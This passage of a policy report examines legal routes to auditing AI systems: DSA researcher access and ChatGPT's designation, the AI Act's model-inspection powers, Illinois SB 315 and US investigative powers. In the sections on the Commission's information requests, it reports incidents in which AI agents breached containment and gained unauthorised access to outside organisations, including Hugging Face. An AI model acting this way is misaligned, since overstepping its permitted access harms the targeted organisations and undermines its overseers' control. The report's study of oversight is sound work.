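The Commission can fine companies that break the DSA up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. On 5 December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data and faults in its public database of advertisements. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix its transparency and researcher access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). X therefore has until about mid-January 2027.

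The Commission has also accepted binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress and opened proceedings against other companies. All this enforcement concerns public data. It shows the Commission is willing to punish a company for obstructing researchers, but it doesn't help an applicant whose request is still with a coordinator. The delay so far has come from the vetting stage, before any company has a duty to hand over non-public data.

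### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service under the DSA's strictest rules. The DSA has no category for chatbots. It defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT can do this when it looks for information online. OpenAI reported that 159.1 million people in the EU used the search function each month, well above the threshold.

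The Commission described ChatGPT as a hybrid service because it responds to prompts in several ways, including by searching the web. How the DSA classifies an AI system depends on how the company packages it. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports that, before the decision, a Commission source contrasted ChatGPT with Grok, which is built into X. The DSA can cover Grok as part of X, which the Commission has already designated. A popular chatbot that had no search function and was not part of a designated service might fall outside Article 40.

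It is not clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Many conversations involve no web search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the people who use search are only some of ChatGPT's EU users. The decision does not seem to separate search from ChatGPT's other functions. Snapchat is a possible precedent for a narrow reading, since the Commission designated it for its social network and not for its private messages.

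Article 34 of the DSA requires a company to assess the risks of its service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ChatGPT's chat function could be one of those systems. Their view is reasonable because the same model writes the answer whether or not it searches first, and a user may move between the two in one conversation. The argument is harder to extend to a bank's customer-service bot that runs on an OpenAI model, because the bot is the bank's product and not part of ChatGPT.

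The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months from notification to comply, "i.e. by January 2027", while PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December. After the deadline, researchers can apply for ChatGPT data, and the Irish regulator will decide on applications because OpenAI's EU base is in Dublin. A decision on an application filed in early January would be due around the end of April.

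### Could "data" include a model?

Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data". Companies have used this gap to interpret the term as aggregated, anonymised and ready-made datasets, according to a summary of Annabell (2026), *Regulating a floating signifier*. The delegated regulation's text supports a much wider reading. Its preamble lists "current examples" of the data researchers can request and says that this data may evolve. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but researchers may also request data that isn't listed. This option is useful because the catalogues are, according to Weller, highly superficial.

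| Material | Support in the regulation | Could a researcher get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Output logs | Lists users' interactions and the content each person saw | Probably, in a secure environment |
| Results of system tests | Lists tests of new features before launch | Probably, if they concern a systemic risk |
| Internal documentation | Lists records of changes to moderation systems, and requires documents that explain the data | Some of it |
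| Training data | Not listed | Perhaps a sample or an index |
| Model weights | Not listed | Very unlikely |

The entry on system tests is the most promising for an AI auditor. The regulation's example is A/B tests, in which a company gives two groups of users different versions of a feature and compares the results. A test of whether a new version of ChatGPT gives worse answers about elections would also seem to qualify. But if OpenAI had never run such a test, it could answer that the data did not exist, and Article 40 gives researchers no right to make it run one.

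The best argument that researchers can request training data comes from the DSA's preamble, which gives training data and algorithms as examples of the data regulators can demand under Article 40. Paragraph 4 of that article also uses the word "data" for what researchers can request, and it would be odd if the word had a narrower meaning there. A researcher would still have to show that the training data were necessary to study a particular risk. Someone who suspected that ChatGPT ignored small-language news sites might reasonably ask how many pages in each language OpenAI had used, but would struggle to justify a request for a copy of all the training data.

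OpenAI could point out that paragraph 3 lets only regulators make a company explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. This suggests that the legislators wanted researchers to study a service's effects and regulators to examine its inner workings. This is a strong objection to a request for weights, but not a decisive one to a request for test results, which the regulation expressly mentions.

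Researchers probably could not obtain model weights under the regulation. Weights are data in the ordinary sense, and they fit the broad definition of data in another EU law, the Data Governance Act. But the regulation borrows that law's definition of a secure processing environment and not its definition of data, and all the regulation's examples describe what happened on a service or how the company ran it. A coordinator would probably also think that a researcher could study most systemic risks through logs and test results, without exposing OpenAI's most valuable secret. An auditor who needs to know what is inside the model would have to rely on someone else, such as the Commission, which can inspect general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.

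A realistic first request might come from a university team studying the 2027 French presidential election. The team could ask for an anonymised sample of conversations about the candidates, the sources ChatGPT cited, how often users clicked on them, and the results of any tests OpenAI had run on election questions. It would need to explain how it would remove personal details from the conversations, since people reveal their political views in them. France votes in April, so a team that applied in January could study the election afterwards but would almost certainly get the data too late to warn anyone beforehand.

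### Audits that the company pays for

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The company chooses and hires the auditor, typically a professional firm, so outside researchers can't use Article 37 to gain access.

The hired auditor has much better access than a vetted researcher. The company must provide all relevant data, open its premises and answer questions, and the auditor doesn't need to spend months persuading a regulator. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the DSA, while a vetted researcher chooses a question about a systemic risk and may discover a risk that the company never considered.

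An auditor may go easy on a client. The DSA tries to prevent this by barring fees that depend on the result, limiting an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same company, and restricting other work for the company in the year before and the year after an audit, but a strict auditor may still lose a client.

Auditors sometimes reach conclusions that companies dislike. Pornhub refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that reasoning and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The repeated finding is good evidence of FTI's independence, but it also shows that a bad report does not by itself make a company change.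 Under Article 37, the company must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month, but it can explain why it will not follow them and describe what it will do instead.

The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but can remove confidential information from the public version. The Commission and the national coordinator receive the full text. Scott and Jahangir note that the reports assess compliance with the DSA and do not establish whether users are safe. Outside auditors could still cite a weakness in a published report to show why they need particular data under Article 40. ChatGPT's first audit is due within about a year of its new duties taking effect, so researchers who apply in January will not have an audit report on ChatGPT to cite.

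## The European Commission's power to inspect general-purpose AI models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to demand access to a general-purpose AI model and to fine a provider that refuses. It can ask for the model's weights, which no court appears to have ordered a frontier developer to hand over. The Commission can appoint outside auditors to examine a model on its behalf, but they can't use this power on their own. By early December, the Commission had sent providers questions but not publicly reported inspecting a model.

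The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. According to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a repost of the Commission's press release, providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

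### From an alert to a fine

Articles 90 to 93 and 101 of the Act set out the Commission's powers over these providers.

| Step | What must be shown | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel has reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model qualifies as one with systemic risk | The Commission may use the powers below |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance, or the panel needs it for its work | The provider must supply documents and answers |
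| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information was insufficient to assess compliance, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risks | The provider must give access to the model |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate. An order to reduce a systemic risk also needs an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern | The provider must comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
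| Fine (Article 101) | The provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules, gave misleading information, or refused information, access or a measure | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, most of them academics, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. An alert needs a simple majority and must include the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and the provider's contact details, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel needs the agreement of only a third of its members, or 20 people, to ask the Commission to request information from a provider.

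The Commission can act without an alert. It can send questions to any provider whose compliance it wants to check, as long as it states the legal basis and purpose of the request and warns of the possible fines.

*Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, requires the AI Office to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before evaluating a general-purpose AI model. For an ordinary model, the Office must also show that the provider's information did not settle whether the provider was complying. For a model with systemic risk, it can instead rely on its investigation of that risk, and Article 92 does not require it to send written questions first. The Office may also begin with a "structured dialogue" about the provider's internal testing and safeguards.

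A provider facing corrective measures can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. If a provider refuses access, these articles don't let officials search its offices or seize its files. The Commission could fine the provider and perhaps restrict the model's sale in the EU. The fine could be up to €300 million for a provider with a turnover of €10 billion. A developer with a large European business would probably fear a sales restriction more than a fine.

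### What access can include

Article 92 mentions access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, is much more specific. The Commission can demand:

- access through an API
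- the provider's internal access
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction

The list only gives examples, and access can extend to everything available to the provider's employees. For instance, an expert with these rights could switch off part of a model's internal activity and see whether the model still refused a dangerous request.

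The comparison with employees may help an auditor most, because it can cover items that officials did not think of in advance. The regulation does not name training data or output logs, but some of a developer's staff work with both. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI could not even query the main model involved.

Each Commission decision demanding access must specify the components, technical means, conditions and deadline, and the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. An investigation into whether a model helps with cyberattacks could justify access to a version without safeguards, but perhaps not to all the code OpenAI or Anthropic used in training. The decision can also set a minimum speed, without which a provider might comply through a connection too slow for the thousands of test questions an evaluator wanted to send. More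 generally, the provider must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

A provider might object that the Act never mentions weights and that an implementing regulation can fill in a law's details but not add to it. No court has ruled on this objection, but it seems weak because the Act refers to "further" technical means and gives source code only as an example.

It is less clear where the Commission would inspect a model's weights. The regulation would allow it to ask for a copy or to work on the provider's machines. A copy would make it harder for the provider to interfere, but it would also give thieves a second target, so providers would probably resist handing one over.

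### Turning off the provider's logs

The Commission can require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise the provider could prepare its model for the test questions and learn what the investigators suspected. Few other auditors have had this much privacy. In the *Pickett* case, for example, Cybergenetics wanted to film the defence's expert at work.

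But companies also use logs to detect intruders, and a provider might need them to show that a bad result came from a mistake in the test. The best compromise would probably be to keep recording who connected and when, but not the questions and answers. The words "to the extent necessary" would allow this, and a provider could reasonably ask for it.

### How the Commission chooses experts

Outsiders can take part in an evaluation only if the Commission appoints them. It can find them in several ways:

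- It can publish a call for expressions of interest and build a standing list, from which it can later pick people without another competition.
- It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.
- It can use an EU public procurement procedure.

The Commission chooses which model to evaluate and for what purpose. An auditor can therefore offer their services but can't apply to inspect a particular model, whereas a vetted researcher can apply for particular data under the Digital Services Act.

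Experts must be independent of AI providers. To assess this, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources an expert shares with a provider, any contracts the expert has had with any provider in at least the previous 12 months, and whether the expert has carried out evaluations for the Commission before. Each expert must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

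None of these connections automatically disqualifies an expert. That flexibility is probably necessary, because few people know how to test a frontier model and many of them have worked with developers. Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the scientific panel, co-founded Apollo Research, a safety organisation that has tested OpenAI's models before release. A strict 12-month ban could exclude many people with such experience, as the protective order in the New York lawsuits may do. But an evaluator who hopes for more work from developers may be too gentle with them. Publishing declarations of interest helps others judge that risk, and the 2025 regulation on the scientific panel, available on EUR-Lex, calls for its members' declarations to be public.

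Experts also have a duty of professional secrecy under the EU treaties, even after their work ends, and must follow the AI Act's confidentiality rules. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether they have suitable security procedures or access to someone else's. The second option could help a small non-profit that works with a university with strong security.

### What a provider can object to

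A provider can send the Commission reasoned observations about an expert's qualifications or independence, but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the criteria. It may also do so if there is serious doubt about the expert's independence or the expert fails to protect confidential information. Nothing in the regulation suspends the evaluation while the Commission considers an objection.

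The provider could also go to the EU's General Court to challenge the Commission's demand for access. A lawsuit does not normally suspend an EU decision, so the provider would have to give access or risk a fine while it waited for a ruling, unless a judge granted interim relief.

A provider cannot refuse access by claiming that the model contains trade secrets. The regulation protects secrecy by requiring the people who receive the information to keep it confidential. The Commission therefore has a much simpler path to source code than Civio had in the BOSCO case or X Corp. had against OpenAI.

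The Commission can order interim measures, including a ban on making a model available, before it opens formal proceedings. It must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. It must also show a prima facie breach of the Act, one that appears to exist on the available evidence. The Commission has five years from the conduct at issue to impose a fine. Any step in its investigation restarts that period, but the total normally can't exceed ten years.

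### Who can see the file

If the Commission is considering a fine, it opens proceedings and must give the provider its preliminary findings before deciding. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can also ask to see the Commission's file, which might include evidence from competitors or businesses that build products on the provider's model.

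The provider receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's secrets removed. The outside lawyers, economists and technical experts it hires can see nearly all the documents in full, but they may not share the contents with the provider. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from them. These advisers can't see the Commission's internal documents or its confidential correspondence with the scientific panel.

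These rules protect a company's right to defend itself but don't give journalists, researchers or members of the public a right to see anything. A business that builds on the model can formally complain about its provider, but it can then only give its views before the Commission closes the resulting case. An outside technical expert is more likely to see the file by working for the company under investigation.

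### What outside experts may publish

The implementing regulation gives appointed experts no right to publish their findings, and it doesn't require the Commission to publish an evaluation report. An expert who discovered a serious fault would tell the Commission, which might have it fixed without explaining it to the public. The expert could perhaps publish a general account of their methods if it revealed nothing confidential and their contract allowed it. Experts should try to settle this before accepting an appointment. Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, must commit to making their results public.

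The Commission has some freedom to disclose more. Once proceedings are open, it can require a company to identify the secrets in each document, justify each claim and supply a version without them. If the company does not respond, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. It may also reject a claim of secrecy, or decide that an overriding interest favours disclosure. The company then has a week to object. If it does, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before releasing the material.

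These provisions mainly help the Commission prepare the file for the provider under investigation. But the Commission can also ask companies to mark the secrets in its decisions, which suggests that it expects to publish edited versions. A member of the public could request an evaluation report under the EU's general rules on access to documents, but the request would probably have little success while an investigation was open.

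### The first requests for information

News reports have dated the Commission's first requests to both August and October 2026, probably because it sent at least two rounds. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first round went out on 24 August.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that week's requests in an interview reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they:

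- prevented people or AI from stealing a model
- decided how much access to give external evaluators
- responded to safety recommendations from outside
- monitored the use of released models

More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name any recipients. OpenAI and Anthropic probably received the August requests, but neither has confirmed it, and neither immediately answered Euractiv's questions.

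Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company cannot be fined for ignoring a simple request until the Commission follows up with a formal decision, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. Euractiv describes a similar practice under the AI Act, in which the Commission sends a second request before it fines a company for not responding. Article 101 of the Act does not mention a second request, so a provider would be unwise to count on one.

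OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which generally calls for independent external testing of the most advanced ones. The developer still arranges that testing and controls access. The AI Office can check whether the testers saw enough to do their job by asking the developer, which may be fined for a misleading answer. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report published by the AI Office, covers evaluators' qualifications and independence.

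### What the Commission asked about the intrusions

The October requests followed the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a similar incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

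The scientific panel discussed the incidents with Virkkunen at a special meeting on 9 October and then contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which a model had breached containment, any effect on the EU, and changes to their risk assessments and safety and security practices.

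Some coverage mixed up the two rounds of requests. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen mentioned requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* attributed these to the panel's advice. But those were the topics of the August requests, and Constantin reports that Virkkunen had already described the first requests in her opening remarks to the panel on 9 October.

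The Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that it could do so in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, which suggests that it had not yet demanded access to either company's models.

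If the Commission does inspect a model, it may need outside help. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a similar figure for staff working on AI safety. Auditors whom the Commission has not appointed can still send evidence to the AI Office, which has launched a complaint tool and a separate one for whistleblowers. A well-documented fault found through black-box testing might persuade officials to look inside the model.

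### The dispute over the research exemption

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when the intrusions happened. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is "placed on the market". Some lawyers argue that this exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's powers.

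The Act's definitions support them. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. OpenAI did not supply its agent to Hugging Face in any ordinary sense.

According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official gave Euronews a different interpretation. The official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they begin to apply if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This is sensible policy, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale, but it is a doubtful reading of the law, since Article 2(8) depends on whether a company has released the model and not on what the model has affected. The Commission also had to ask both companies whether the EU was affected, so it may have lacked some of the facts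 needed to support even the official's argument.

Another sentence in Article 2(8), which excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, might help the Commission more, since the agents certainly reached real systems. But the Act defines this as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

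The Commission's best argument concerns models already on the market. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell advanced models in the EU and must assess and reduce the systemic risks those models pose. The exemption for testing before release would not cover an escaped model that was already on sale in the EU. An incident involving an unreleased model might still reveal a weakness in how the company assesses or secures its released models. The Act's preamble supports reading the duty to assess and reduce risks broadly, because it calls for measures throughout a model's lifecycle, but it can't override an exemption in the Act itself.

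An earlier Euractiv article reported that OpenAI had also notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. This makes it slightly awkward for the company to argue that the Act has nothing to do with the incident, although a company can report an incident as a precaution without accepting that it was required to.

The exemption gives a company weaker grounds for refusing to answer questions than for opposing a fine or an inspection, because the AI Office needs facts to work out whether the exemption applies, and changes to the company's safety practices may affect its released models too. The company could much more easily contest a demand for the weights of a model that has never left the laboratory. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have to wait until a model is released to inspect it, which would be too late to prevent an accident during testing.

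Virkkunen says the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). Others have renewed calls for AI liability rules, which Jahangir (2026) discusses with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Such rules could give injured people a new way to obtain evidence, particularly if they revived the disclosure provisions of the withdrawn AI Liability Directive.

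### Source code of high-risk systems

The AI Act sets stricter conditions for access to source code when an authority investigates a high-risk AI system, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Under Article 74(13), a national market surveillance authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also show that it has exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

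An authority investigating a welfare-fraud model like Rotterdam's might therefore have to do more to see the code than the AI Office would to demand a frontier model's weights. But the authority could get the training data more easily, because Article 74(12) gives it full access to the relevant datasets without those two conditions.

### Tests ordered by British regulators

Some British regulators can order a company to carry out a test. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority require a company with "strategic market status" (substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity) to perform a specified demonstration or test. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, require a regulated online service to let it remotely view the results of a test or demonstration as it runs.

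The power to have a model tested is useful when a company has never checked for the problem an auditor suspects, because FOI requests and Digital Services Act applications can't help in that case. The European Commission can test the model itself, while a British regulator can make the company do much of the work. However, the company may be able to prepare for the test or influence how it runs.

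These British powers apply only to particular companies and services, not to frontier developers in general. The AI Security Institute, which specialises in frontier models, depends on developers' cooperation. Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority can also obtain reports from outside specialists, known as "skilled persons", but an auditor can act as one only if chosen.

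## Audit laws and investigative powers in the United States

Illinois will require the largest developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require such audits.

No American authority appears to have a power like the European Commission's to inspect a frontier model's weights. Federal and state officials can demand documents and written answers from developers, but outside experts mostly examine models on terms the developer has agreed to.

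### Who must have an audit in Illinois

SB 315 is formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its audit duty applies to a company that meets two conditions:

- It has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning.
- It and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

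The Act covers models that a company has not released. Developers must explain how they manage the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state emergency management agency a summary of their internal-use assessments, normally every three months. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore find it hard to argue, as some lawyers do under the EU's AI Act, that the law does not apply to a model until it goes on sale.

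The Act covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Harm from a chatbot that gave one patient a dangerous dose, or from a biased welfare model, would not qualify.

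### What the auditor checks

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as large platforms do under the EU's Digital Services Act. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with technical experts in frontier-model safety. The state does not approve auditors or limit how many years a developer can keep the same one. The state Act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that earns consulting fees from a developer could audit it, but the auditor must disclose any conflicts of interest in its report.

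The audit tests compliance with the Act's safety provisions, not whether a model is safe. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, protects unreleased weights, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. If a developer has promised to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can check whether it ran the tests. But a developer that promised only weak tests could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

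The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material departures, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the evidence examined. The Act calls for audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which are much better established for company accounts than for AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, argues that talk of auditing is ahead of the science. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor could verify that a developer had followed its own procedure, but might not be able to tell whether the procedure worked.

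### What the auditor may see

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The Act doesn't mention source code, training data or weights in this context. An auditor could probably use records and interviews to verify that a test took place. To check that the developer had reported the result correctly, the auditor might need to run the test again. That would be a good argument for access to the model, but not necessarily for a copy of its weights.

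Developers can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials, and can require the auditor to work on their premises. These restrictions could become as severe as the terms Cybergenetics offered in *Pickett*, which allowed only handwritten notes. A developer could still breach the Act if its restrictions prevented the auditor from seeing necessary material.

The penalties for obstructing an auditor are less clear. The Act penalizes a developer that fails to have an independent audit but does not separately list refusing an auditor access. To penalize a refusal, the state attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the necessary evidence was not the audit the Act requires. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so neither the auditor nor a member of the public could ask a court to enforce access under the Act.

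The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.01 percent of revenue, far below the EU's 3 percent. A large developer might fear the publicity of a failed audit more than the fine.

### What the public learns

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". It can remove material only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Technical evidence that the developer broke its own safety policy might be a trade secret, but the finding itself would not be one merely because it was embarrassing.

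The Act gives the state only a redacted copy of the report, but it also exempts any unredacted copy the state holds, along with the auditor's working papers, from freedom-of-information requests. Legislators evidently expected that officials might sometimes obtain these documents. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. An attorney general who suspected the published version was misleading could try to obtain the full one through an investigation.

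### How California and New York differ

Illinois's SB 315 borrows much from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). All three apply to similar companies and require them to publish safety frameworks. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley describes SB 315's audit requirement as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

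| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

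In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 instead requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. This indirectly helps outside auditors by giving them published promises to test with black-box access. If the results suggest that a developer lied, auditors can report it to the attorney general, who can sue over materially false statements.

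Illinois's SB 315 lets the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow instead of undergoing the Illinois audits, but only if it requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent.

### Demands before a lawsuit

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand information from most companies without suing them. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order a company to answer questions in a written report, even if it doesn't suspect the company of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions. Among other things, it asked how the companies tested for harm to children.

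A civil investigative demand is the FTC's tool for investigating a possible violation. The process usually works like this:

1. The FTC authorises an investigation and describes the conduct it is looking into.
2. It demands documents, written answers or testimony that may be relevant.
3. The company negotiates the scope with FTC staff and can petition the commission to narrow or cancel the demand.
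4. If the company still refuses, the FTC asks a federal court to enforce the demand. Disobeying the court's order can be contempt.

In July 2023 the Washington Post published a civil investigative demand in which the FTC asked OpenAI about its training data, its methods for assessing risks before release, and complaints about false statements by ChatGPT. An auditor would ask these questions, but the FTC does not appear to have published the answers. Federal law limits the agency's release of trade secrets and exempts material obtained through such demands from freedom-of-information requests. The FTC can publish its own conclusions, as its staff did in a January 2025 report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers.

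Many state attorneys general can make similar demands under consumer-protection laws before filing a lawsuit. A company can ask a court to limit or block a demand. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), for example, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld an order blocking a demand from the Texas attorney general because he had probably issued it in retaliation for Media Matters' reporting about X.

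The FTC and state attorneys general could demand safety tests, internal warnings and perhaps a model's weights if relevant to an investigation. These demands are designed to collect existing evidence, not to let officials experiment on a developer's systems. An outside auditor can send officials a complaint or work for them as an expert, but can't make officials investigate or share their findings.

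### The federal framework and export controls

The June 2026 executive order on frontier models called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly says it does not create a licensing requirement. A developer that joins may be bound by an agreement, but the order gives officials no right to inspect a model whose developer declines. It gives outside auditors no rights either, and they can't examine the framework's terms because the government has refused to release them.

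Export controls have given the government more leverage. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result works like a licensing system, regardless of how the order describes it.

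The power to stop a release puts pressure on developers, but it is different from a right to inspect. Officials can demand records to enforce the export rules and can ask for information when a company applies for a licence. A developer may also agree to testing in the hope of getting its model back on the market. None of this entitles an independent auditor to take part or the public to see the results.

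### Constitutional objections

Developers can raise three main constitutional objections to audit and disclosure laws. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak, the Fourth forbids unreasonable searches, and the Fifth requires compensation when the government takes private property.

#### Compelled speech

The government has considerable freedom to require factual statements about products. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that made lawyers disclose certain costs in their advertisements. It reasoned that advertisers have little constitutional interest in withholding purely factual and uncontroversial information. The Court also said that disclosure rules must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

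Companies reply that safety reports require them to give opinions on disputed subjects. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) gives them some support. In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked parts of a law requiring social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that having to describe what counts as a catastrophic risk is similar. The comparison is weaker when the developer must report a fact, such as whether it ran a promised test. It is weaker still when the developer must give an auditor existing records, because it does not have to tell the public anything at that stage.

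#### Unreasonable search

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses, but the Supreme Court has allowed broad demands for their records. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), it upheld an FTC order for reports because the inquiry was within the agency's authority, the demand was not too indefinite, and the information was reasonably relevant.

Surprise inspections are harder to justify. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on the spot, because hotel owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before being punished for refusing. SB 315 seems to avoid this problem. The auditor is a private firm hired by the developer and cannot enter by force, and the attorney general must go to court to penalize a developer for refusing access.

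#### Taking of property

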